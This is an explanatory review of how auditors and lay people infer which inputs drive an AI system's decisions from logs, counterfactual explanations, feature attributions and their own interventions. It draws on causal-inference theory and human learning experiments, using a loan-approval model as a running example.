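# How well people recover an AI system's causal structure from explanations and from logs

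## What it means to recover an AI system's causal structure

Regulators, internal reviewers and outside auditors who check an AI system often want to know which of its inputs drive its outputs. They can read records of what the system did or explanations of why it did it. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists have studied what readers learn from such material. Most participants in their experiments have been lay volunteers or students, though some newer studies use a language model as the reader.

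The causal structure of an AI system consists of the inputs and intermediate steps that change its output when someone changes them, along with the direction of each change. For example, suppose a lender uses a model to approve or decline loan applications, each of which contains an income and a postcode. The model might use income alone, postcode alone, or both. An auditor suspects that it uses postcode, which often correlates with ethnicity. If the auditor learns that income affects the decision, but not whether a higher income helps or hurts the applicant, they have recovered only part of the causal structure.

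### Logs, explanations and interventions

A log records inputs, outputs and events, but not why an output occurred. The lender's log would have one row per application, listing the date, income, postcode and decision. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls software tools along the way. Its log of messages, tool calls, errors and results is called an execution trace.

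An explanation is a statement or display that gives a reason for an output. "The model declined your loan application because your income was £21,000" is a causal explanation. "With an income of £25,000 you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, since it describes how the output would have differed if an input had been different. Other explanations are numbers. Feature importance is an unsigned score of how much an input mattered to one output. Feature attribution is signed, so it shows whether the input pushed towards a label or away from it. The step-by-step reasoning text that language models write before an answer is harder to classify, because it is part of the record of what the model produced but readers usually take it as an explanation.

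An intervention means setting an input to a chosen value and observing what the system does. For example, an auditor takes a declined application, changes the postcode but not the income, and resubmits it.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review lists as including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system such as the lender's as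 high-risk apply only from December 2027.

### Pearl's three levels

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

One question of association is how much more often the lender's model declined applicants from northern postcodes than from southern ones. It concerns P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given an observed x, and the auditor can answer it by counting rows in the log.

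How often will the model decline if the auditor sets the postcode to a northern one? This is a question about intervention. Pearl writes the answer as P(y|do(x)), where "do" means that somebody set the value of x rather than observed it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes this operation as disconnecting a variable from its usual causes and setting it to a constant. Income affects where people live, so a northern postcode in the log is evidence about income. When the auditor sets the postcode, it no longer depends on income, and any change in the decision comes from the postcode field.

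The model declined one applicant, who had an income of £21,000 and a northern postcode. The counterfactual question is whether it would have approved her if her postcode had been southern. This is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

Knowledge at a higher level of this hierarchy can answer questions at lower levels, but generally not the reverse. In an example from Pearl's note, a shop cannot tell from past sales data what doubling a price would do, because customers will react to the new price. Similarly, a controlled drug trial cannot establish what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) turned this point into a theorem about structural causal models. Such a model has four parts: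 background variables determined by factors outside the model, variables inside it, a function that computes each inside variable from the others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the lender's case, one function produces incomes, another produces postcodes, and the credit model is the function that produces decisions. For almost all structural causal models, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined. For instance, if low earners mostly live in the north, the log may fit an income rule about as well as a postcode rule.

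An auditor with access to software can run the same case twice, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute the answer to any causal question. If the model is deterministic and its inputs are completely recorded, the auditor can therefore answer the counterfactual question about the declined applicant with an intervention, by changing her postcode and running the model again. The definition in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) requires all other external factors to stay fixed. A language model that samples its words at random doesn't meet that condition without extra work, and neither does an agent that browsed a website that has since changed.

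Some philosophers doubt that the upper two levels are distinct. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. An auditor can leave that dispute open, because the step from observing a system to intervening on it is what separates a postcode rule from an income rule.

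### What moves the model and what causes default

Even if the auditor establishes that postcode changes the decision, this doesn't show that postcode causes people to default. Postcode predicts default because areas differ in wages and job security, and a model trained on past loans will learn this pattern. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal score for features, lists several ways an input can predict an outcome without being a cause that anyone could act on, such as by serving as a proxy. The paper also notes that a real cause can receive little predictive importance.

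An "intervention" can mean a change to a model's input or a change in the world. Editing the postcode on a loan application changes only that field, whereas moving house may also change a person's rent, commute and job, and through them the chance of repaying the loan. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction between predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model uses, and causal attribution, which identifies the features to intervene on in the world.

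Readers easily mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world, partly because of the vocabulary. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods by default explain "the model, not the world", while terms such as "reasons" and "decision factors" invite people to infer causes in the world. Specialists make this mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, and finds that no standard attribution method supports these readings without strong additional assumptions.

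Feature attributions do not all describe the model in the same way. Many are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To compute them for a model, one reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. The result depends on how one computes the expected output while some inputs are still unknown. The interventional version breaks the correlation between known and unknown inputs, while the observational version keeps it.

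The credit model shows how the interventional and observational versions differ. Suppose its score equals income alone, postcodes are coded by average house price, and both inputs are standardized, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both has a score of −1. The interventional version assigns −1 to income and 0 to postcode. In the observational version, learning the postcode first lowers the expected score to −0.8, because people in poorer areas tend to have lower incomes, while learning it after income changes nothing. Postcode is assigned the average of these two effects, −0.4, and income gets the remaining −0.6. The observational version therefore attributes 40% of the score to postcode, even though the model doesn't use it.

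Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. The observational values still gave the index some importance, while the interventional values gave it none. They then trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans and, in a simulation, reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much further than following the observational ranking.

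In their last test, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the observational ranking did better, recovering more of the true 40 from a sparse regression model. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as a source of controversy. The interventional version is better for finding out what the lender's model uses. The gene result is also limited as evidence about causes in the world, because spreading credit over correlated genes helps to find candidates for further testing but cannot separate a cause from the genes that merely accompany it. Chen and colleagues do think the observational version is useful for audits, since it can expose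 a model that uses correlated inputs as a substitute for a sensitive feature its makers left out.

### Four ways to score recovery

The most direct test is to have people draw the causal links. Participants get the names of the inputs and the output and draw an arrow wherever one influences another, and the researcher compares the drawing with the true structure. In the convention that Ambuehl and colleagues set out, an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X may change the distribution of Y while all else stays fixed. The arrows don't show the direction or size of the effect, and their review includes two systems with quite different equations but identical diagrams. Unless the researcher also asks for signs and strengths, someone who believes that a high income hurts a loan application will score as well as someone who knows that it helps. People may also draw the arrow from income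 because income usually matters for loans, regardless of the evidence they were shown.

Forward simulation is a test in which a person predicts the system's output for a given input. It is easy to run, but a person can pass it while misunderstanding how the system works. Suppose the credit model uses only income, and in 90 of 100 applications a low income goes with a northern postcode and a high income with a southern one. A participant who believes the model declines northerners will predict those 90 decisions correctly, despite having the causal structure entirely wrong. If the tester then changes only the postcode in those 90 applications, the participant will expect every decision to flip. None will, so the participant's score on them will fall to zero.

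Simulated readers are cognitive models or language models that stand in for human participants. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models in this role can score well by solving the original task themselves, with little help from the explanation being tested.

Counterfactual simulation comes closer to an intervention. A person sees one case with its output, then predicts the output after the researcher changes the input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used this method with human participants and with language models as judges. The readers saw a yes/no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a changed question, first without the model's explanation and later with it. The difference in accuracy between the two phases measures what the explanation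 contributed.

The value of this test then depends on the alterations. If the altered loan applications change income and postcode together, as the two tend to vary in real data, the participant with the postcode theory passes again. A reader can also repeat the original answer, which will be right whenever the alteration doesn't change it. Hong and Roth found that the measured benefit of an explanation depended strongly on how they had changed the questions, so a score from this test means little without a description of the changes.

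In studies of failures, researchers ask for the cause of a single bad outcome, such as a wrongly declined application or an agent run that went off course. The test resembles what auditors do after a complaint, but it requires one right answer, and sometimes there is none. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) begins with an easy case, in which Bob was denied a loan because of bad credit and would have got it with good credit. The cause is harder to name if a lender's model declines anyone with a low income and also anyone from a listed postcode, and both apply to the same applicant. Changing either input alone leaves the decline in place, so a test that varies one input at a time identifies neither as a cause. One could blame the pair as a whole or split the blame equally, but the paper calls neither option satisfying. Even a correct answer may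 explain only one case, since an auditor may rightly name income for one applicant and never learn that postcode decided the next one.

### Why a readable explanation need not be faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Judging it requires evidence from the system itself, unlike judging readability, which depends on the text and the reader.

An explanation can be plausible but wrong about the cause of a decision, because the process that writes it need not be the process that made the decision. Hong and Roth collected what they call post-hoc explanations, in which a language model answers first and is then told to justify that answer without changing it. The justification need not mention what produced the answer. They cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated such rationales and the model's predictions stayed the same. The same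 problem can arise without a language model. The lender's template letter could say "we declined your application because of your income", and this would be just as clear and plausible if the lender's model had used only the postcode.

Such a letter might even improve people's predictions. Hong and Roth, following earlier work, treat success at simulation as a special case of faithfulness, whether the predictor is a human or a language model. This seems too generous when inputs are correlated. Applicants who believe the letter will expect low earners to be declined, and they will mostly be right because most low earners live in the listed postcodes. The letter misleads them only about low earners outside the listed postcodes and high earners in them, so an auditor has to find or construct such cases to detect the problem.

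## What a log can show, and how people read it

The lender's log may already contain the cases that distinguish an income rule from a postcode rule. Suppose it has 100 rows, each for an applicant who lives in area A or area B. The model approved all 45 high earners in area A and declined all 45 low earners in area B. The other ten applicants are five high earners in area B and five low earners in area A, so the two rules predict different decisions for them.

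The 90 matching rows fit a model that uses only income and a model that uses only area equally well. They also fit two models that use both. One approves only people who have a high income and live in area A, and the other approves anyone who meets either condition. The four models make different decisions only in the ten mixed rows.

| Applicants | Income only | Area only | Both needed | Either enough |
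|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with high income in area A | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 45 with low income in area B | decline | decline | decline | decline |
| 5 with high income in area B | approve | decline | decline | approve |
| 5 with low income in area A | decline | approve | decline | approve |

The auditor needs both kinds of mixed row to identify the rule. If the model declined the high earners in area B, it might use area alone or require both a high income and area A. The auditor can tell which only from the model's decisions on low earners in area A.

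An auditor who reads a random sample may miss these rows. In a large log with the same proportions, a sample of 20 has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of containing no mixed rows, and about a 60% chance of missing at least one of the two kinds. Searching the log for mixed rows works better than sampling, if there are any. If every high earner lived in area A and every low earner in area B, all four rules would fit a million rows as well as they fit the 90 unmixed rows here.

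### Markov equivalence and hidden inputs

Some questions about causes can't be answered from a log, however long it is. For example, if income and area are linked, a high income may let people move to area A, or living in area A may give people access to better-paid jobs. Suppose, on the first account, that half the applicants have a high income, and that 90% of high earners but only 10% of low earners choose area A. On the second, suppose that half the applicants live in area A, and that 90% of them earn a high income, compared with 10% of the people in area B. For 100 applicants, both accounts produce the same log, with 45 high earners and 5 low earners in area A, and 5 high earners and 45 low earners in area B. Whatever the numbers in the log, either causal direction can produce them, because P(income) × P(area | income) always equals P(area) × P(income | area).

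Causal structures that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence are Markov equivalent. An observer can't tell them apart by observation alone without already knowing something about the strength of the links. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that, with three variables, the chain X → Y → Z is equivalent to the reversed chain and to a fork in which Y causes both X and Z. In all three, X and Z are independent once Y is known. An observer can identify the structure in which X and Z both cause Y, because there X and Z are independent when Y isn't known. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015), in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, count 25 possible diagrams for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

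The auditor of an AI system can discard many of these diagrams, because the direction of the links into the output is known. The credit model receives the form before it issues a decision, and the decision can't change the income on that form. This leaves 12 of the 25 diagrams for income, area and decision. The auditor doesn't need to know how income and area are related, so the 12 diagrams reduce to four possible answers: the decision depends on neither input, on income only, on area only, or on both. With ten inputs there are 1,024 such answers. Direction becomes uncertain again if people reapply, since someone may change the figures on a second form because the model declined the first.

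Knowing the direction doesn't help with correlated inputs, as the 90 matching rows show, and inputs missing from the log make the problem worse. Suppose the model looks up each applicant's employment status in an outside database and the log leaves this out. If all the high earners have permanent jobs and none of the low earners do, then even mixed rows that seem to favour income over area would fit a model that uses employment alone. Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* that someone who sees two things occur together can't tell whether one causes the other or both have an unobserved common cause. The auditor could raise the income on a declined form and resubmit it. If the model still declined it, the auditor would know that income alone didn't explain the decline, but wouldn't have learned about the employment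 database.

### Causal illusions in summary tables

Auditors may read totals instead of rows. Suppose the credit model uses only income, so area has no effect. It will have approved 45 of the 50 applicants from area A and 5 of the 50 from area B, and those rates of 90% and 10% look like strong evidence that area matters. Psychologists call a belief in a causal link that doesn't exist a causal illusion. The auditor can dispel this one by splitting the table by income, which shows that the model approved every high earner and declined every low earner in both areas.

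A more careful statistic doesn't remove the illusion. Bramley and colleagues use causal power, the probability that a cause brings about its effect in the absence of other causes. It equals the rate of the effect with the cause minus the rate without it, divided by the share of cases that would lack the effect without the cause. For area A this gives (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.89 out of a possible 1. But the measure assumes that other causes are independent of the one being measured, and income isn't independent of area.

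People can also miss a real cause because they never examine it. Ambuehl and colleagues describe Schwartzstein's theoretical result that someone who ignores a variable at the start may never learn that it matters, and may grow more convinced that the variables they track are the important ones. Hanna and colleagues observed this among seaweed farmers. An auditor who tabulates decisions by area and never by income is in a similar position, and a longer log would only add tables that confirm the wrong answer.

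Other people's interpretations can also change how someone reads a table. In an experiment by Kendall and Charles, which Ambuehl and colleagues review, participants studied rows of three yes/no variables and then chose actions. An interpretation shown with the data could bias their choices by suggesting that the data fitted one causal structure rather than another. But each interpretation ended with advice on what to choose, and that advice had a similar effect when given without any account of the data, so participants may simply have followed it.

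### What people learn from observation alone

Experiments on learning causes by observation have produced both near-perfect and near-random results. *Learning Deterministic Causal Networks from Observational Data* (Deverett and Kemp, 2012) reports one of the clearest successes. The experimenters told 36 people from a university community that some rectangles on a screen were detectors of a rare particle, and that an active detector always activated every detector it pointed to. Without manipulating the detectors, participants saw patterns of active and inactive ones and then drew the links. Every pattern stayed on the screen. All 36 correctly drew the network in which one detector activates two others and the network in which either of two detectors activates a third.

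Most of the participants also solved two networks with five detectors. White had used the same two networks in 2006, with sentences about the populations of species in a nature reserve, and few of his participants found the answer even when he explained how to infer it. Deverett and Kemp suggest that their participants may have done better because they had already practised on 32 smaller problems, or because detectors may be easier to think about than animal populations. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. People who fail with a log in one format may succeed with the same information in another.

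*Successful structure learning from observational data* (Rothe, Deverett and colleagues, 2018) identified two conditions that help people infer causal structure from observations. The first is that the system is deterministic, so a cause always produces its effect. The second is that each observed pattern has a single root cause. In four experiments, people did well if either condition held and poorly if neither did. A fifth experiment found no evidence that one condition mattered more than the other.

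Many failures come from noisy systems. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study by Lagnado and Sloman in which participants watched 50 trials of a probabilistic three-variable system, then chose among five possible structures no better than if they had guessed. More data may not help, since Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) note that people without strong background knowledge often learn little from correlations, even when they see many cases.

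A deterministic credit model can look noisy to an auditor if its log omits an input such as employment status, because two applicants with identical rows can get opposite decisions. A hidden input therefore limits what the log can establish and also makes the log harder to read.

When data fit several causal structures, people seem to prefer the tidier ones. Deverett and Kemp repeatedly showed participants a pattern in which all three detectors were active. Any of 51 networks could have produced this pattern, and 18 could have produced nothing else, so repeating the pattern couldn't distinguish among those 18. Participants still overwhelmingly drew the three most symmetrical networks, and their confidence rose as the pattern recurred. The 90 matching rows of the credit log might affect a reader in the same way, since each fits whichever rule the reader already has in mind.

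Checking rules that someone else has proposed is easier. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants saw pairs of candidate models of a four-variable system, each leading to a different investment recommendation. They could open any of 18 charts showing correlations in the data. Three fifths of them consistently rejected models that didn't fit. They did this by checking whether a predicted correlation existed, and rarely opened the charts needed to judge its size. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, which suggests that the other participants lacked the ability rather than the motivation. Ambuehl and colleagues also mention studies in which people matched an ideal statistical learner, including one by Nam and colleagues with an observation-only condition.

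An auditor could similarly check whether approval rates still differ by area among people with the same income. But this works only if the right rule is among the candidates and the log contains mixed rows.

### Time stamps and the order of rows

Most logs list events in time order, and people rely heavily on order when they judge causes. McCormack, Frosch and colleagues (2015) gave children and adults statistical information, temporal information or both about a three-part mechanical system. Participants of all ages mostly followed the order of events, even when the statistics contradicted it. *Time in causal structure learning* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) found that when three events always occurred in the same order, people could still tell a chain from a fork by how much the intervals between events varied.

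These habits help when one event in a log leads to the next, as it may in an AI agent's log, but a loan log lists separate people. Gong and colleagues describe experiments by Rottman and Keil in which participants saw a series of results with a story implying that the results were independent of each other. Many still judged causes by how the values had changed since the previous result.

This habit of comparing each row with the one above would work poorly on the credit log. If its 100 rows are in random order, income and area both change in about 41% of neighbouring pairs, while area changes and income stays the same in only about 9%. A reader would mostly see the two inputs and the decision change together or not at all.

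### When people choose their own tests

An auditor with access to the model can construct mixed rows instead of waiting for them to appear. *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003) was among the first studies to compare what people learn from watching a system with what they learn from setting its variables. According to Bramley and colleagues, participants could make only one intervention on a single variable. In a later study by Coenen and colleagues, reviewed by Ambuehl and colleagues, people could intervene freely and picked the correct one of two three-variable diagrams 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lagnado and Sloman's chance-level result came from a task with five options and a noisy system, so the gap between their result and that of Coenen and colleagues doesn't measure the value of intervening.

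In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison. They recruited 306 adults aged 22 to 35 online and showed them a machine with four objects. Some of the objects, called "nexioms", could switch the machine on. For half the participants, the machine needed all the nexioms at once (an AND rule), and for the other half any one of them was enough (an OR rule). There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, so participants began with 32 possibilities.

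A third of the participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Another third each watched one of these people's tests and results, so they had the same evidence. The final third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Each combination of group and rule had 51 people.

| Group | Found the exact objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
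| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

Choosing the tests raised accuracy on the objects by 24 percentage points compared with watching them. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly 19 points in either direction, so the experiment supports a benefit but gives only a rough estimate of its size. Under the OR rule, all three groups generally did better, and the people who ran their own tests still did best.

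Since the watchers had the same evidence as the testers, missing information can't explain their lower scores. Samiei and colleagues argue that people learn more when each result answers a question they were asking. Alternatively, people may pay less attention when they have nothing to do. The 12% is harder to interpret. If the people in that group couldn't tell which objects the other person had tested, the outcomes would have misled them, and their score would reflect the harm of mismatched evidence more than the value of control. Under either interpretation, an auditor who designs tests but receives only a vendor's results from different ones is at a disadvantage.

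Even people with full control found the AND rule harder than the OR rule. They ran 9.6 tests on average, compared with 6.4 for the OR rule, and 34 of the 51 found both the rule and the objects, compared with 48 of 51. In earlier studies, adults who only watched tended to assume an OR rule. An auditor with the same tendency could miss that a credit model requires both a high income and an address in area A. Changing one input at a time will reveal both causes if the auditor starts from an approved applicant, but neither if the auditor starts from a low earner in area B, who fails both conditions. Testing all four combinations would settle the question, but with ten yes/no inputs this would take 1,024 runs.

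Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models on the task, with 24 trials for each rule. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 22 trials with the AND rule and all 24 with the OR rule, a higher success rate than the average person's. DeepSeek's chat model solved 1 AND trial and 11 OR trials. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the top human performers on AND rules, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

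### Mistakes that remain

People who can choose their own tests don't always choose useful ones. Gong and colleagues point out that badly chosen interventions can be worse than watching, and that people often pick a test that would confirm or refute their favourite hypothesis over one that would tell them more about all the possible hypotheses. An auditor who suspects an income rule might submit a high earner from area A and a low earner from area B, even though all four rules in the table predict the same two decisions.

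People also forget earlier evidence. Bramley and colleagues paid participants to work out the causal structure of noisy systems through a series of interventions, in which they could set several variables at once. In the model that best described the successful participants, people choose tests to reduce their uncertainty, forget much of the evidence from earlier trials, and compensate by favouring structures close to their earlier judgments. This is a sensible way to cope with a poor memory, since an earlier judgment preserves some of the evidence behind it, but it also preserves early mistakes. An auditor who saves every result doesn't have to rely on memory, but may still cling to a first impression.

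*Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015) describes a similar pattern in systems of three and four variables. Participants did well overall, but each judgment depended on the one before, and they struggled when variables often switched on by themselves. The paper's model doesn't track the probability of every possible structure. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a later version in which the learner keeps one diagram in mind and revises a few links after each new result, giving less weight to older evidence.

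Judging links separately leads people to mistake indirect effects for direct ones. Suppose the lender's system turns income into a risk grade and bases its decision only on that grade. When the auditor changes the income, both the grade and the decision change, so the auditor may correctly draw an arrow from income to the grade but wrongly add one from income straight to the decision. In three experiments reported in *Causal learning with local computations* (2009), Fernbach and Sloman found that people systematically added such false links. The order in which people saw the data also affected their answers.

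To check for the extra link, the auditor has to change the income while holding the grade fixed. Changing one variable at a time can't rule the link out if every step is reliable, because the grade always changes with the income. A chain of N variables has (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 possible shortcuts like this, or one for three variables and 36 for ten. Fernbach and Sloman's participants made fewer such errors after training.

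## A direct test of explanations against observations

In the experiments described so far, people had to work out causes from records or their own tests. An auditor can also ask someone who knows the system to explain it. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023) compared what people learn about causal structure from explanations and from observations. They describe their experiment as the first to do so.

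### The devices and the explanations

The participants were 156 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific, with an average age of 38. They tried to figure out how a series of imaginary devices worked. Each device had three parts, A, B and C, each with a light that came on when the part was active.

A part with no incoming link had a 50% chance of activating. A part with an incoming link had a 10% chance of activating by itself. Each link from an active part had a 90% chance of working, and one working link was enough to activate the part it led to. The links never formed a loop, which left 25 possible diagrams.

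Participants saw six devices for ten trials each. After every trial they could add, reverse or remove arrows on a diagram, and they earned three cents for each link they got right. Evidence from earlier trials stayed on the screen. Fifty people saw only the lights, 53 received only explanations, and 53 had both.

The explanations came from a robot. The researchers told participants that it was always truthful but not always as informative as it could be. It used four templates:

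- "B activated because A activated."
- "B activated, but not because A activated."
- "B would have activated if A had activated."
- "B would not have activated, even if A had activated."

Nam and colleagues count "B activated because A activated" as true if both were active and B would have stayed off without A. This counterfactual definition fails when A and C are each enough to activate B, as it would for the lender's applicant who had both a low income and a listed postcode. The researchers therefore used a looser definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which A still counts as a cause if B would have depended on A with C off.

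A true explanation can also describe an indirect effect. If A activates B and B activates C, the robot can truthfully give A as the reason for C, even though A has no direct link to C. Someone who draws an arrow for every "because" will add the same kind of false direct link that Fernbach and Sloman's participants did.

### The ideal learner

Nam and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It starts by giving each of the 25 diagrams a probability of 1/25. After each trial it computes:

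Pₜ(d) = Pₜ₋₁(d) × Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | d) / K

Here d is one of the possible devices, and Pₜ₋₁(d) and Pₜ(d) are its probabilities before and after trial t. The letter e stands for a complete account of the trial, including which links worked. The learner can't see the links, so several accounts may fit the same lights. P(e | d) is the probability that device d produces e, and P(x | e) is the probability that the robot gives explanation x after e. Σₑ means adding up the results for every e that fits both the lights and the explanation. K is the total for all 25 devices, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

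A learner who sees only the lights leaves out P(x | e) and sums over every e that fits the lights, while a learner who has only explanations sums over every e that fits the explanation.

A device with two parts, A and B, gives a simpler example of the calculation. The learner starts by treating three options as equally likely: A activates B, B activates A, or there is no link. If A activates B, then A is active half the time. When A is active, B stays off only if it fails to activate by itself (probability 0.9) and the link also fails (probability 0.1), so B is active with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The probability that both parts are active is therefore 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455.

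| Lights on | A→B | B→A | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| Only A | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If both lights come on, the learner should give each direction a probability of 39% and no link 22%. The trial is evidence of a link but not of its direction, because the two directions are Markov equivalent. For a learner who knows the exact strengths of the links, a trial with only A on favours B→A by 10 to 9. But to reach odds of 10 to 1, that learner would need 22 more trials with only A on than with only B on, and only about one trial in ten has a single light on.

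If both lights come on and the truthful robot adds, "B activated because A activated," the probability of A→B rises to 100% after a single trial, because the explanation would be false if B→A were true or if there were no link.

### When some explanations are false

That certainty depends on the robot never being wrong. Suppose it makes a false statement with probability q. When both lights are on, it can choose among four statements: "B because A", "A because B" and the denial of each. In every case, exactly two of them are true. Assume that the robot is equally likely to pick either true statement when it is right, and either false statement when it is wrong.

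Under A→B, "B because A" is true unless B activated by itself, so the 0.455 splits into 0.405 where the statement is true and 0.05 where it is false. After hearing it, the learner gives A→B a weight of 0.405(1 − q) + 0.05q, B→A a weight of 0.455q, and no link a weight of 0.25q. If one statement in ten is false (q = 0.1), the probability of A→B is 84% instead of 100%. It falls to 70% if one in five is false, and to 39% if half are false, which is the same probability the learner would have reached from the lights alone.

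Hearing the same explanation again helps if the errors are independent. If one statement in five is false, a second "B because A" on another trial raises the probability from 70% to 91%. But a lender's template letter may give the same wrong reason every time, and then more letters provide no further evidence.

Observations can expose a false explanation. Suppose the learner who gives A→B a probability of 84% then sees A's light come on alone in two trials. This would be rare if A activated B, so the probability of A→B falls to 31% and the probability of no link rises to 64%. A learner who attends only to explanations would still be at 84%.

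### What participants learned

Nam and colleagues estimated accuracy as the share of links that people got right, counting a correctly omitted link as right. In their statistical model, all three groups started at 45.7% accuracy because nobody had any evidence yet. The table also shows how often people changed a link from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as a share of all responses.

| Evidence | Accuracy after ten trials | Changed right to wrong | Changed wrong to right |
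|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 43.6% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Explanations | 70.6% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Both | 66.7% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

The observers learned almost nothing. They corrected links about as often as they spoiled them, and their accuracy stayed flat even on devices where the ideal learner steadily improved. They scored 43.6%, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three options for each pair of parts, but a person who never drew an arrow might have done just as well. The 25 diagrams fall into six types, ranging from no links to three. If each participant saw one device of each type, that person would have got 8 of the 18 pairs right, or 44%.

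Explanations roughly doubled the odds of getting a link right, compared with observations. The figures in the table are imprecise, with a 95% interval from 51% to 86% for the explanation group. But the difference between explanations and observations was clear in the preregistered main analysis.

Adding observations to explanations made no significant difference to how accurately people identified links, either overall or for any of the six types of device. But it raised the ideal learner's odds of getting a link right by about 40%, so the lights contained useful information that people failed to use.

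To find out why, Nam and colleagues calculated how well the ideal learner predicted each person's answers, first with all the evidence the person had and then with the explanations alone. For 48 of the 53 people who had explanations and also saw the lights, the version with explanations alone predicted their answers better. The researchers conclude that people based their answers mainly on the explanations even when they could see the lights.

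The comparison is between someone who makes perfect use of the observations and someone who makes no use of them, so it doesn't prove that people ignored the lights. A participant who tried to use the lights but did it badly would probably look more like the second, and the observation group's results suggest that most people do it badly. The difference matters for auditing because an auditor who never opens the log needs a reason to look at it, while one who misreads it needs a better display or some training.

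### Misread denials

People had trouble with negative explanations. When both lights on the two-part device are lit and the truthful robot says, "B activated, but not because A activated," the ideal learner assigns a probability of 60% to B→A, 33% to no link, and 7% to A→B. A→B remains possible because B may have activated by itself in that trial.

With three parts, the ideal learner chose a reversed link and no link about equally often after a denial, each 41% to 44% of the time. Participants chose no link more often. Those who had only explanations chose the reversed link about 32% of the time. Those who also saw the lights chose it 41% of the time when both parts had been active and 28% when both had been off. They seem to have taken two lights coming on together as a sign of a link, so they weren't ignoring the lights completely.

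Denials also affected what people believed about the third part, A. After hearing that B had activated but not because of C, participants drew an arrow from A to B 31% of the time and from B to A 22% of the time. The ideal learner drew these arrows 24% and 31% of the time, respectively. People apparently assumed that if C hadn't activated B, then A had.

An auditor of a credit model rarely has to wonder which way causation runs, but could be misled by the habit of reading "not because" as "no link". Suppose the model approves only people who have a high income and live in area A. It declines a low earner from area B, and the lender tells her, "We would not have approved you, even if you had lived in area A." This is true, because her income was too low. An auditor who concludes from it that the model doesn't use area would be wrong, since the model declines high earners from area B because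 of where they live.

### How far the result applies to audits

The researchers had guaranteed to participants that the explanations were true. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee may have encouraged people to rely on the explanations too much. The experiment can't show whether people would pay more attention to the lights if they knew the robot sometimes made mistakes. This matters for auditors because AI systems do give false explanations.

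Besides giving reasons, the explanations conveyed the order of events. "B activated because A activated" implies that A came first, whereas the lights showed only which parts ended up active. People rely heavily on order, so observers might have done much better with time stamps. The 27-point gap between explanations and observations is therefore a poor estimate of how much explanations would add to a time-stamped log. Nam and colleagues planned to add timing to the observations in later experiments.

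The explanation group did far better even though the display format may have put it at a disadvantage. The screen showed past observations as pictures, but participants had to read past explanations row by row, which could have made explanations harder to combine across trials.

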